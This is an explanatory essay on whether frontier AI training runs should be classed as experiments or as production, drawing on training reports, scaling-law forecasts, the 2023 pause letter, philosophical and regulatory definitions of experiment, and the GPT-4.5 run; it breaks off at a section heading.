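# Are AI training runs experiments? The argument from unpredictable capabilities

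## Training runs and the argument that they are experiments

A training run is one continuous effort to fit an AI model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, to data or rewards. People disagree about how to classify the training of a frontier model, one about as capable as the best in existence. Some call it an experiment, because nobody can say beforehand what the finished model will be able to do. Others call it production, because formulas fitted to small models forecast how the large one will turn out, and the rest is engineering. The dispute is partly about words, but the choice of word affects how companies and governments handle the work, because people attach different safety procedures to experiments and to production.

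### How developers make a frontier model

Current frontier models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple connected units. The strengths of the connections are the model's parameters. Engineers do not write the model's skills into it. The parameters start random, and training adjusts them in small steps to reduce a number called the loss. A language model processes text in tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next, so a model that always predicted the right token with certainty would have a loss of zero.

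All this takes compute, the computing resources used in training, usually measured by the number of arithmetic operations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by over 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The leading companies publish little about how they train their systems, so openly documented projects are more informative. In one of the most fully documented, *K2-Horizon*, the K2 Team (2026) released a family of six models with the data, logs and code. The largest has 375 billion parameters and competes with other open models rather than with the strongest closed ones.

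Developers begin with trial runs, which are smaller or shorter than the flagship run that produces the model meant for use. They use these runs to compare design choices or test the flagship's set-up. The K2 Team, for instance, had to decide how many tokens its flagship run should process between parameter adjustments. It trained narrow networks of three sizes, trying nine learning rates (which set the size of each adjustment) for every setting, and found that halving the planned number of tokens lowered the final training loss by 2.7 to 5.1 percent. The gain was smaller on text kept out of training, and at one of the three sizes halving made the result slightly worse. The team halved the number for the flagship run based on this evidence.

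Some trial runs serve mainly as rehearsals for the main run. *No Second Run* (SII and Xinxu AI, 2026) describes two pilots, stopped after 1 trillion and 3 trillion tokens, and a main run of 11.8 trillion tokens that the team lacked the resources to repeat. The team used the pilots to find faults and did not try to extrapolate scores from them. One fault was that work had become badly unbalanced among the model's specialised parts in two layers, although the average across all layers looked normal. After repairs and changes to the data, the mean score on 22 benchmarks (standard tests) at the 1-trillion-token mark rose from 47.78 in the first pilot to 51.96 in the second and 56.83 in the main run. Because so much changed at once, it is impossible to tell how much each repair contributed to the gains.

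The flagship run begins with pretraining, which uses most of the compute and teaches the model to predict text and other data. The K2 flagship processed 15.1 trillion tokens in 450,000 steps. Late in the first phase its loss averaged 0.88, which (with natural logarithms) means it typically gave the right token a probability of about 0.41. About every 250 steps the team saved a checkpoint, a copy of the model that can be tested or restarted from. Every half hour a monitoring program checked for ten consecutive steps with the loss above 0.97 and a peak above 1.2. If it found them, it restarted the run from a checkpoint saved before those steps. Apart from these routine restarts, the run went back to an older checkpoint 40 times. Near step 199,555 the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. Restarting from just before the jump mostly reproduced it, and the run got past that point only after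 going back to step 196,000.

During pretraining, developers see the loss and many internal statistics at every step, and they can test any checkpoint they keep, though the scores are hard to interpret. SII and Xinxu AI took checkpoints from their main run, trained each one briefly on worked examples and tested it again. Between 4.1 and 7 trillion tokens, the untuned checkpoints seemed to stall at an average score of around 61, while the tuned versions improved from 65.34 to 66.83 on a separate set of tests. Among ten later checkpoints, the ranking before tuning correlated with the ranking after it at only 0.438, where 1 would mean the same order. The team tuned each checkpoint with a single random seed, so small gaps between neighbouring checkpoints are weak evidence, but the results still show that a raw model's score is an uncertain guide to what it will do once training is complete.

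Post-training covers the later stages, which shape how the model reasons, acts and answers. Before it, the K2 Team added an intermediate stage that increased the amount of text the model could handle at once from about 8,000 tokens to about 512,000. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning: the model attempts a task, a checker scores the attempt, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. From one checkpoint, the K2 Team trained five specialists in areas such as search and scientific reasoning, then merged their parameters into a single model. The team found out what the merged model still lacked, such as competence with unfamiliar agent software, only by testing it, and used a last round of training on demonstrations to address those gaps. Developers commonly alternate between training and testing like this until the model meets their specification. According to the *International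 AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use, rather than from size alone.

Evaluation, the systematic testing of a model, takes place during all of these stages and continues after them. Its purpose is to find capabilities, which are things a model can do when properly prompted and equipped, whether or not anyone has tested for them. This makes it hard to show that a model lacks a capability. CFG's policy article *Unexpected capabilities* uses lying as an example. If a model lies in one test out of a hundred, the testers know that it can lie, but if it lies in none, they know only that it was honest in those hundred tests. Results can still determine what a developer does next. In April 2026, Anthropic decided against general release of its model Claude Mythos Preview because of a large increase in capabilities,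 and gave access only to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

That was a company's own decision about one model. A procedural safety control is a required step, such as a review, a test, a limit or a stop rule, that applies whoever is in charge. It can apply at any stage, including before a run starts. Late in 2026, Anthropic postponed pretraining its next frontier model by six weeks, to January (Linford, 2026, *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge*). This decision was also voluntary, but Anthropic asked Congress to consider an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before significantly more capable frontier models help to improve future ones. A law requiring that wait would be a procedural safety control.

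### How the word "experiment" entered the debate

Machine-learning researchers have long used the word "experiments" loosely for their runs. The present argument rests on an observation that Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, then at Anthropic, made in February 2022 in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*. The loss of large models falls predictably as developers add compute, data and parameters, but the models' specific capabilities and outputs are hard to foresee. The researchers thought this predictable improvement would drive rapid development, while the unpredictability of capabilities and outputs would make the consequences of that development hard to anticipate.

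The word "experiment" became a public slogan on 22 March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that gathered more than 31,000 signatures. The Institute, a non-profit focused on large-scale risks from technology, called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories would not stop quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. It wanted the pause used to develop shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. It complained that developers were racing to build systems that "no one – not even their creators – can understand, predict, or reliably control".

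The letter has "experiments" in its title, but its body never calls training an experiment or explains the word. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days later, came closer to an explanation. Asked whether anything like this had happened before, the Institute cited research on recombinant DNA, genetic material that scientists join together from different sources. Researchers had halted recombinant DNA experiments over possible hazards, and in 1975 a conference at Asilomar prohibited some of them and drew up rules for doing the rest safely. In this comparison, a large training run corresponds to the hazardous experiment. The comparison also explains why the Institute asked for such a narrow pause. It would cover only the largest runs, with compute as a rough stand-in for a model's power, and leave other AI research alone.

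In April 2023, Bowman, who worked at New York University and Anthropic, published *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023), an essay setting out views he believed were fairly common among the people who build these systems. He first noted that OpenAI had used scaling laws, fitted formulas that give a model's expected loss from compute, model size and data, to predict an overall measure of GPT-4's performance from small models that together used about 0.1 percent of the resources. But he argued that although loss correlates with average usefulness, it mostly can't be used to predict when a model will acquire a particular skill, and that a laboratory training a model larger than any before it is "buying a mystery box".

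His main example was GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. It could learn a new task from a few examples within one conversation, and OpenAI seems to have discovered that this worked for practical tasks only after training the model. GPT-3 also did better on hard problems when users asked it to write out its reasoning, but people discovered this several months after the public had begun using it. The developers therefore learned about the first ability once the training run ended, but still didn't know about the second.

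On the day OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in 2025, the journalist Alex Kantrowitz interviewed the company's chief research officer, Mark Chen, and asked about reports that it had needed to stop and restart the model's training (Kantrowitz 2025, *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen*). Chen replied that there was nothing special about this model, since with OpenAI's foundation models "they're all experiments". He said that running them often means stopping, analysing what is going on, perhaps intervening, and restarting, and that OpenAI had done the same with GPT-4 and its o-series of reasoning models.

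A moment earlier, Chen had made training sound much more like a production schedule. He said that OpenAI uses all its previous models to project how the next one should perform, and that GPT-4.5 was the next model in that trend. He said even the name reflected this, because the model matched what the trend implied a "4.5" should be. Chen evidently felt no conflict between his two statements. He also used the word for a different reason than the Future of Life Institute did. The Institute was worried about results that nobody could predict, whereas Chen was talking about researchers interrupting a run to diagnose it, which they might do even if they had a good idea of how it would turn out.

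### The two arguments

Neither the Institute nor Bowman set out the argument for the experiment framing step by step. Put in order, it runs:

1. Nobody can know in advance what capabilities a training run will produce.
2. An activity whose result nobody can know in advance is an experiment.
3. So training runs are experiments.
4. So developers and governments should govern training runs as experiments.

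The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that developers cannot always predict what behaviours will emerge in new models. A defender of the argument can accept this cautious version of the first step, as long as the unforeseen behaviours may include capabilities that matter for safety. The last step calls for the sort of precautions people take when an outcome is uncertain: someone outside the team reviews the plan before work starts, the team keeps the model contained until it has found out what the model can do, and everyone agrees beforehand on what would make them stop. This step also relies on an unlisted assumption, that whatever justifies those precautions for other experiments also applies to training runs.

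The argument for the production framing has the same shape:

1. Scaling laws forecast the result of a training run from smaller runs.
2. Work whose result people can forecast is production.
3. So training runs are production.
4. So standard production procedures should govern training runs.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) provides the best-known support for the first step. Shortly after the run began, OpenAI's researchers accurately forecast GPT-4's final loss using models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the compute. They had built their methods to scale predictably because very large runs leave little room for tuning along the way. Ganguli and colleagues also stressed the surprises, but they thought scaling laws were moving development away from trial and error towards "a predictable engineering process". The K2 Team similarly writes of small-scale experiments that inform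 the recipe for a production run, and it treats automatic restarts as routine operation. A defender of the production framing can therefore agree that trial runs are experiments but hold that the experimenting is over, or nearly over, when the flagship run starts.

Treating training as production does not imply lighter rules, since makers of aircraft and medicines work under strict ones. Production procedures for training would mean a written specification, checks on the training data, tolerances for the loss during the run, approval for any change to the recipe, and acceptance tests before the model is released. These procedures depend on someone being able to write down in advance what a good result looks like and which defects to test for.

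The premises call for different kinds of evidence. Whether anyone can predict a model's capabilities, and how much scaling laws forecast, are empirical questions that researchers can answer by comparing forecasts with results. Whether an unknowable result makes an activity an experiment, or a forecastable one makes it production, is a conceptual question that no measurement of a model will settle. A person might also reject both rules, arguing that one activity can be both an experiment and production. The two conclusions about governance are practical. They depend on which procedures catch dangerous results and how much time and money those procedures take, and somebody could favour the procedures of one framing while preferring the other as a description.

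The two empirical premises are compatible. One concerns capabilities and the other, in its best-supported form, concerns loss. Bowman accepted both, as did Ganguli and colleagues. The arguments conflict only when one side counts the loss as the result of a training run and the other counts everything the finished model turns out to be able to do.

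## What makes an activity an experiment

The argument for calling training runs experiments needs the rule that any activity whose result nobody can know in advance is an experiment. The rule is plausible because most experiments have uncertain results, but they typically share other features too, and one of those might be what makes them experiments. Five features recur in definitions: deliberate intervention, an uncertain outcome, the aim of learning something, a controlled comparison, and results that other people can reuse or repeat.

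### The five marks

In 1831 the English polymath John Herschel distinguished observation, which is noting facts as they occur, from experiment, which is deliberately setting causes to work and varying them. Hansson (2015), in *Experiments*, dates the modern meaning of "experiment" to about this time. Earlier writers used the word more broadly, and some of the "experiments" in David Hume's *Treatise* are systematic records of everyday experience. By Herschel's distinction, an astronomer who watches a star explode is observing, even if the explosion surprises her, because she did nothing to cause it.

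Kroes (2015) argues in *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems* that an experiment requires uncertainty about its outcome. An experimenter in a laboratory chooses the system and the conditions for studying it, but she does not control how the system then behaves. If she did, she could predict the outcome with certainty and would have no reason to run the experiment.

Morton's *Acting to know* offers a simple test for whether an act aims at learning. An act done in order to know something succeeds only if knowledge results. If a company learns nothing from a project but gets everything it wanted and is satisfied, it was not experimenting in this sense. Many acts other than experiments also pass the test. Morton's examples include asking for the time and wiping one's glasses.

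A controlled comparison means changing one thing, keeping everything else the same and measuring the difference. Webster and Sell, two social scientists whom Kroes quotes, define experiments by this kind of control. They count a study as an experiment only if the investigator sets the independent variables (the suspected causes) before measuring the dependent ones (the effects). The website Machine Learning Mastery quotes an old editorial that applies a similar definition to machine learning, where an experiment requires several learning runs under different conditions rather than a single run.

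Hansson treats repeatability as essential. He defines an experiment as a procedure in which people intervene in an object of study, aiming at an outcome that is predictable in at least some respects. He adds that nobody needs to know beforehand which aspects of the outcome the set-up determines, or how, so his definition does not necessarily conflict with the rule under test. A farmer who plants a new variety of seed may have no idea what it will yield. But if the same seed in the same soil gave an unrelated yield every time, she would learn nothing from planting it. If "nobody can know the result" means that nobody knows it yet, the activity can still be an experiment in Hansson's sense. But the phrase might also mean that the set-up does not determine the result in any respect, which his definition rules out. Where people use "experiment" more loosely, he suggests calling his narrower sense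 a "controlled experiment".

### Definitions written for statistics and for ethics

The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* gives an international definition of research and experimental development (R&D) for use in measuring it. An activity counts as R&D only if it is novel, creative, uncertain, systematic, and transferable or reproducible. Uncertainty here includes doubt about whether a project will reach its goal and doubt about how much time and money it will take.

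Even so, uncertainty about the result does little to show that an activity is an experiment. A pathologist performing a routine autopsy doesn't know the cause of death beforehand, and nobody at a weather station knows what temperature it will record tomorrow, but the OECD counts neither activity as R&D. It does count a special investigation of deaths to establish the side effects of a cancer treatment, and work on new ways of measuring temperature. A company that takes apart a competitor's product may be unsure what it will find, but the OECD excludes this too, because the knowledge already exists in the industry.

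The OECD wrote these criteria to measure R&D, which includes theoretical work that involves no experiment, so an activity that fails them could still be an experiment in some other sense. But they do show that people whose job is to draw this kind of line did not consider uncertainty enough.

In 1979 a US national commission produced *The Belmont Report*, which became the basis for later American rules on research with people. The commission wanted to separate research from ordinary medical practice to make clear which activities needed review. Practice aims to diagnose, prevent or treat illness in particular individuals. Research is designed to test a hypothesis, draw conclusions and so contribute to generalizable knowledge, and it usually follows a formal protocol. The commission thought the boundary had blurred partly because people call notable departures from standard practice "experimental"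 without defining the term carefully. It wrote that a procedure is not automatically research because it is experimental in the sense of new, untested or different.

That comes close to rejecting the rule outright, but the commission still wanted radically new procedures to be tested in formal research early on, to find out whether they were safe and effective. It treated a procedure's novelty as a reason to start an experiment, but not as enough to make the procedure one. The commission also leaned towards thinking that ordinary practice needed better oversight, though it did not propose new regulations.

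The Common Rule, the main US regulation on research with human subjects, keeps part of this definition but drops the mention of a hypothesis. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 46.102 Definitions* (2014) defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". The word "designed" makes the purpose of the work decisive, so a careful study counts as research even if it finds nothing useful. A doctor who happens to learn something while treating a patient has not done research. Millersville University's *Does my project meet the Federal definition of research?* explains generalizable knowledge as information that should expand the knowledge base of a scholarly field.

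The US Food and Drug Administration's definition, which Marshall University presents alongside the Common Rule's, covers any experiment that involves a test article (the product under study) and one or more human subjects. Generalizable knowledge is not a criterion, so the same treatment can be research under one set of American rules and ordinary practice under the other.

### Experiments without a hypothesis

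The commission's wording suggests that a researcher starts with a hypothesis, but many philosophers of science reject this as a requirement. Steinle (1997), in *Entering New Fields*, described what he called exploratory experimentation, which is not driven by a specific theory. Scientists typically turn to it when they have no theory of a subject, or even no suitable concepts for it. Steinle found that it still follows systematic guidelines.

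Franklin (2005), in *Exploratory Experiments*, compared two studies of yeast. In the early 1980s Lynna Hereford's group wanted to know why a cell makes more histones, the proteins that DNA winds around, as it prepares to divide. One theory was that the cell changes the amount of messenger RNA, the molecule that carries a gene's instructions. Another was that the amount stays the same and the cell changes how fast it makes protein from it. The group measured the histone RNA every few minutes and found that it varied dramatically. In 1998 Paul Spellman's group published a study that lacked a target gene chosen in advance and used instruments that measured virtually all the messenger RNA in the cell at once. From about 400,000 measurements, the group identified some 800 genes whose RNA levels changed over the cell cycle, compared with about 100 known before.

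Spellman's group had no hypothesis about any particular gene, but a great deal of background theory gave it good reason to look at messenger RNA and the cell cycle. It also synchronised the cells before sampling them, so that differences between samples could be interpreted. Feest and Devezer (2025) similarly treat the systematic variation of parameters as crucial to exploratory research, and Schiaffonati (2015) argues that the traditional idea of a controlled experiment needs revising to accommodate exploration in computing. An experimenter can evidently do without a hypothesis, but she still has to do more than try something and wait to be surprised.

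Other experiments serve a practical purpose rather than an understanding of nature. Hansson calls an experiment directly action-guiding if the outcome looked for is one that people want and the intervention is one they might use in ordinary life to get it. Examples include a clinical trial of a painkiller and a farmer's experiment, called *hungoo* in Mende, a language of Sierra Leone, such as planting two seeds in adjacent rows to see which does better. The justification for these experiments is hard to dispute, since you can find out whether doing X will achieve Y by doing X and seeing whether Y occurs.

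Experiments of this kind can take place during production. The builders of the High Gothic cathedrals were making buildings for use, but Hansson sees strong signs that they were also experimenting. They made the pillars of a new cathedral somewhat slimmer than those of its predecessors and learned from cracks in the mortar where the structure needed flying buttresses or other support.

### Engineering as an experiment on society

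Martin and Schinzinger's textbook *Ethics in Engineering*, first published in 1983, presents engineering as a form of social experimentation. A later edition, quoted in *Entering the Social Experiment* (Fisher and Lightner, 2009), describes the experiment as "performed on persons, not on inanimate objects". Martin and Schinzinger compare engineering to trials of new drugs. Engineers can't foresee everything a new product will do once people depend on it, so the people who live with it are in much the same position as patients in a trial. They concluded that engineers should act as "responsible experimenters", explain possible side effects to the public and respect people's right to decide whether to take part.

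Van de Poel (2015) gives a sharper definition in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*. He calls a technology experimental if there is too little operational experience with it to readily assess its social benefits and risks. By this definition, Google Glass, a pair of spectacles with a built-in computer and camera, was experimental, while a new bridge of a known design is not. A technology can also be experimental in only some respects. There are more than fifty years of experience with nuclear power, but that is very little for assessing the storage of waste that has to stay safe for up to 10,000 years. *Experimental Technology & The Principles of Engineering Ethics*, a university textbook chapter, treats being experimental as a matter of degree, so even a new bridge may be somewhat experimental.

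Laboratory tests and simulations reduce the uncertainty, but van de Poel expects surprises anyway. He therefore considers introducing a new technology an experiment, even if nobody planned it as one. He wants the people responsible to make the experiment deliberate, and proposes 16 conditions for judging whether it is acceptable. For instance, those people should first exhaust other reasonable ways of learning about the risks, then scale up gradually, monitor the effects, and be able and willing to stop. He also asks for approval by democratically legitimate bodies, and for those affected to have a say in the experiment and be able to withdraw. He does not require every affected person to consent, partly because that would give each of them a veto and partly because the information they would need may not exist yet.

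This version supports the experiment framing much better than the bare rule does. It replaces an unknown result with an unknown risk to people, which explains why special precautions should follow. The people in charge have a duty of care whether or not anyone wants to learn from the activity, and learning is then something they owe to those they put at risk.

Kroes denies that introducing a technology is an experiment in the scientific sense. In a laboratory, the experimenter stands outside the system, decides what it consists of and can end the trial. Many technologies work only together with laws, institutions and human operators, and nobody controls that whole system from outside. This seems right about scientific usage, and it also matters in practice, because a company can't promise to stop something it doesn't control. But a company that loses control of a risky product hardly owes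 less to the people the product may harm.

If the duty comes from the risk, a critic could still ask why it matters whether the activity is called an experiment. One answer is that medicine already has detailed rules for experiments on people. Van de Poel started from three such codes, including the Common Rule, and adapted their requirements to technologies whose risks may be collective or entirely unknown.

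### Five hard cases

The definitions lead to very different answers in difficult cases. The OECD itself says how to classify pilot plants, and the other answers here come from applying each definition to the case.

| Case | R&D for statistics | Research under the Common Rule | Controlled experiment | Experimental technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery draw | No | No | No | No |
| Exploratory oil well | Not with standard methods | No | Closer to observation | Only if the method or setting is new |
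| Untested surgical technique, used on one patient | Not by itself | No | Only if the set-up can show whether it works | Yes |
| Pilot plant | Yes, while R&D is its main purpose | Only if meant to yield generalizable knowledge | Yes, while the operators are testing the process | Yes, while there is little experience of its risks |
| Classroom demonstration with a known result | No | No | Yes, on the wording | No |

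A lottery fits the rule, since its organisers make sure that nobody can know the winning numbers in advance, but they don't hold the draw to find anything out about the world. An uncertain outcome is therefore not enough to make an activity an experiment. Probability theorists do call a draw a "random experiment", but they use the term for any process with chance outcomes, and that usage has no implications for supervision. An inspector who ran the machine a thousand times to check it for bias would be experimenting in the ordinary sense, although she would have a much better idea of what to expect than someone buying a ticket. A lottery isn't an experimental technology either, because anyone can work out the odds.

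The oil well is a harder case, because the company does drill to learn something. It uses standard methods to find out whether there is oil under one site. It disturbs the ground only to see what was already there, and Hansson counts geological surveys as observation. A well drilled to test a new theory about where oil collects, or to try out a new technique, would have a better claim to being an experiment.

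Suppose a surgeon uses an untested technique because nothing else will help her patient. By the Belmont commission's reasoning, she is practising medicine, though the technique ought to be formally studied soon. If she later compares it with the standard operation in fifty patients and publishes the results, she is doing research. But the first patient probably faced the greatest unknown risk, because no one had any experience with the technique, so her work comes to look more like research as its risks become better known.

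The OECD counts a pilot plant as R&D as long as its main purpose is to gain experience and collect data, even if the owners sell what it produces. Once the plant switches to normal commercial operation, it no longer counts, even if people still call it a pilot plant. But the neighbours still live beside the same unfamiliar process, perhaps running at a higher volume, so by van de Poel's definition the technology may be as experimental as it was before. When a large project serves both purposes, such as the first of a new line of nuclear power stations that is used for R&D while it supplies electricity, the OECD counts as R&D only the extra costs due to its experimental nature.

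The classroom demonstration raises the question of whether an experiment needs uncertainty. The teacher knows exactly what will happen when she drops the metal into the acid. By Kroes's reasoning, she has no need to run an experiment, but Hansson's wording counts the demonstration as one because the result is so repeatable. The students may well not know the result, which suggests that uncertainty is relative to a person. A student who doubts the textbook and tries the reaction herself is finding something out, whereas the teacher is demonstrating.

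An inquiry needs an open question, but the answer need not be completely uncertain. The OECD accepts that repeating an earlier study can produce new knowledge if it finds discrepancies. By convention it also counts the first three phases of a clinical trial as R&D, although few companies would pay for a third phase without expecting the drug to work. An activity can therefore be an experiment even when its result is confidently forecast. This is also a problem for the production argument, which classifies work with a forecastable result as production.

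### Two senses of the word

Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "experiment." An experiment as inquiry is a deliberate intervention to learn something, arranged so that the people doing it can interpret the result and others can use it. An experiment as exposure to unknown risk is an activity that could harm people in ways nobody can yet assess, because there is so little experience with it. The yeast studies were inquiries that put nobody in unusual danger. The surgeon's first operation exposed her patient to unknown risk but wasn't designed as an inquiry. An early trial of a new drug is usually an experiment in both senses.

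Calling something an experiment without running it as one can do harm. Israel's Ministry of Transportation raised the speed limit between cities from 90 to 100 kilometres per hour in 1993, and to 110 in 1995. According to Hansson, the director of the Road Safety Authority called the increase an experiment, but it had no study design, no protocol and no cut-off point for ending it early. Physicians demanded the kind of ethical review that medical experiments on people receive, and the authorities ignored them. More people died on the roads.

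The rule that an unknowable result makes an activity an experiment is false if "experiment" means an inquiry. It is nearly right if "experiment" means subjecting people to unknown risk, provided that the unknown part includes possible harm and somebody is exposed to it. Evidence that a training run is an inquiry would come from what its developers want to learn, what they compare and what they record. Evidence that it subjects people to unknown risk would come from how much experience anyone has with similar models and whom the run could hurt.

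## Which kinds of training run meet the definition

Developers carry out at least four kinds of training run: small trial runs, large rehearsals (which they often call "de-risking runs"), flagship runs and post-training updates to an existing model. Some fit the idea of an experiment as inquiry much better than others. All four are deliberate interventions, but they differ on the other four marks of an experiment.

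| Kind of run | Uncertain outcome | Aim of learning | Controlled comparison | Reusable or repeatable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small trial run | Yes | Yes, its whole purpose | Usually | Yes |
| Rehearsal run | Yes, especially about faults | Yes, its main purpose | Sometimes | Yes, at least for the developer |
| Flagship run | Less about loss, more about capabilities | Usually secondary | Only with a forecast, or within the run | Lessons carry over, but developers rarely repeat the run |
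| Post-training update | Yes | Varies | Often possible, because the original model still exists | Often |

### Trial runs and rehearsals

Small trial runs qualify under almost any definition. The Marin project, an open effort to train language models at the non-profit Open Athena, publishes its trials in detail. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how the team chose the data for its largest model, which has 535 billion parameters. The team sorted its text into 200 groups by topic and quality, then trained just over 1,000 small models on different proportions of each group. It used the results to fit a formula that estimates benchmark scores from the proportions, and used the formula to help choose the mix for the largest model. The small models had no other purpose, and the team published the results for others to use.

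Other trials change a single setting. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports one involving the model's embedding, the part that turns tokens into lists of numbers. The team had been using a technique that holds the overall size of a block of parameters constant, and it seemed to work on the embedding. Then the team raised the embedding's learning rate and measured the gradient, which determines how training adjusts the parameters. The largest spike in the gradient was about 6 times the median at the original rate, about 60 times at a rate 20% higher, and about 700 times at a rate 40% higher. Only the learning rate differed between the runs, so the team could attribute the spikes to the combination of technique and learning rate, and it stopped using the technique on the embedding.

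Rehearsals fit the definition less neatly because their main purpose is to expose faults that nobody has thought of. In the month before the flagship launch, Dial tried to use the new hardware as much as possible and looked through many plots by hand, hoping to notice something he wasn't looking for. One fault appeared about once in 10,000 steps, in about one run out of ten. Part of the model's final layer collapsed because of an error in a calculation that the software split across several chips. It's hard to see what hypothesis would have led him to it. This is close to exploratory experimentation, but rehearsals often lack its systematic variation because a team usually fixes each fault before looking for the next.

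A completed model can also serve as a test of the design for a larger one. Marin had already trained models with 129 billion and 67 billion parameters, and both came within 1 percent of their target loss without any spikes. Dial treated this as evidence that the design was stable. That evidence would not have applied to a very different design, so such a design needed to offer a larger advantage to be worth choosing.

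### How much of the work is exploration

Final training runs take up a fairly small part of what companies spend on developing models. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that these runs made up 9.6 percent of research and development compute spending at OpenAI, 22.6 percent at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai. MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies, disclosed their total spending when they went public in January 2026. OpenAI's total, about $5 billion in 2024, is less certain because Epoch AI pieced it together from press reports about investor documents that relied on projections for the last quarter of the year.

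The companies don't report the cost of each final run, so Denain and Wu mostly calculated it from the number of arithmetic operations:

cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that training achieves. Denain and Wu assumed 15 to 35 percent for pretraining and less for reinforcement learning, with a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. They then drew 50,000 random combinations of the uncertain quantities to see how much the answer varied. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on its video generator, Hailuo 02, whose training might have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12.2 percent, with a 90 percent interval of 6.4 to 23.5. If anything, this share is too low, because they removed the cost of training these models but not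 the cost of the research behind them.

The estimates are rough, but all three are far below half. This supports the idea that companies do most of their exploring elsewhere and that the flagship run is closer to execution. However, some of the remaining money pays for generating artificial training data and for models that the companies never release, rather than for exploration. Experiments also tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending. Nor does cost determine whether something is an experiment, since the first flight of a new airliner is a test flight even though it costs far less than the airliner's development.

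### Why a single run is a poor inquiry

A stronger reason to doubt that a flagship run is much of an inquiry is that it has no comparison run. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, treat research on large models as a matter of finding causes. They define the effect of a change to a training recipe as

τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

The recipe, ψ, is everything the developer controls about training, including the model's architecture, the data and the random seeds. The treatment, *a*, is a change to that recipe, such as adding mathematical texts. The outcome, *y*, might be the loss or a benchmark score. If *y* is a benchmark score, *y*(*a*) is the score with the added texts and *y*(∅) is the score without them. E is the average over any remaining random variation, and the effect, τ, is the difference between the two averages.

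Suppose a developer adds the mathematical texts to its flagship run and the finished model scores 70 on a reasoning test. The texts helped a great deal if the old recipe would have scored 62, but did slight harm if it would have scored 71. To find out, the developer would need a second run with the old recipe. But König and colleagues point out that developers can train a model only once at this scale, so the developer has only the first term of the formula. Even two runs might not be enough to detect a small effect, because a different random starting point can change the loss by up to 4 percent, according to *A Hitchhiker’s Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2024).

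The developer could compare the new model with its predecessor, but the two will usually differ in many ways. König and colleagues note, for example, that newer models need much less compute to reach a given benchmark score. Better architectures might explain this, but developers have also increasingly tuned their training data to resemble the benchmarks. A flagship run can therefore show that a model has a new ability without showing what produced it. That makes the run a poor experiment in the sense of inquiry, even if its outcome was uncertain.

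Researchers can still conduct smaller experiments inside a flagship run. For example, they can make a set of special documents, randomly choose which ones to include in the training data, and test how much the model has memorised of the included and withheld documents. The comparison is imperfect because training on one document changes the parameters the model uses for all the others. Restarts allow another comparison. The K2 Team, for instance, reran the same stretch of training from two different points and learned something about where the jump in its model's loss began.

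### The GPT-4.5 run

OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had elements of both experiment and production. The company released the model in February 2025, and in April it published a recorded conversation between its chief executive, Sam Altman, and three members of the team. According to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, machine-made notes on the recording, the project started about two years earlier, when OpenAI knew that a large new computing cluster was coming. The team spent about a year preparing before starting the run. It did de-risking runs and studied whether improvements that worked in smaller models would still work at larger scales.

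Epoch AI estimates that the flagship run lasted 90 to 165 days and used 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The team started the run before fixing every known problem. "We almost always go into a launch with a lot of unresolved issues," said one member, who explained that waiting to fix them all could delay a run unreasonably. Hardware failures were frequent at first and became much rarer as the team got to know the new machines.

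One fault was in PyTorch, a widely used software library for building neural networks. The team had several problems with seemingly unrelated symptoms, and it voted on the likely cause. The actual cause, a bug in a function that adds up numbers, got the fewest votes. Most PyTorch users probably never triggered the bug, but OpenAI's code did, and fixing it solved all of the problems. The team also made improvements during the run, some of which helped more than it had expected.

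The run also involved the stops and restarts that Mark Chen described to Kantrowitz as normal at OpenAI. His statement that GPT-4.5 matched its projection is weaker evidence of predictability than it sounds, because OpenAI hadn't published the projection for outsiders to check and the team changed the recipe slightly during the run.

The projection also did not cover everything OpenAI wanted to know about the model. The team found nuanced abilities that "were not in anyone's bingo card". In the model's system card, a report on its testing and safety, OpenAI (2025) called the release a research preview and wrote that it was still exploring what the model could do. The card also described GPT-4.5 as "not a frontier model", because it scored below the company's reasoning models on most tests of dangerous capabilities. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI deleted that line within hours, for unclear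 reasons.

Many people outside OpenAI found GPT-4.5 disappointing, but that doesn't show that the training run went wrong, or even that its result was hard to predict. A model can perform exactly as its developer projected and still be too expensive for what it does. *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big* reported at the time that the model cost 15 to 30 times as much to use as GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, and that Altman had warned it "won't crush benchmarks". Altman, however, said in April that people had liked GPT-4.5 much more than OpenAI expected.

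### Forecasts as a comparison

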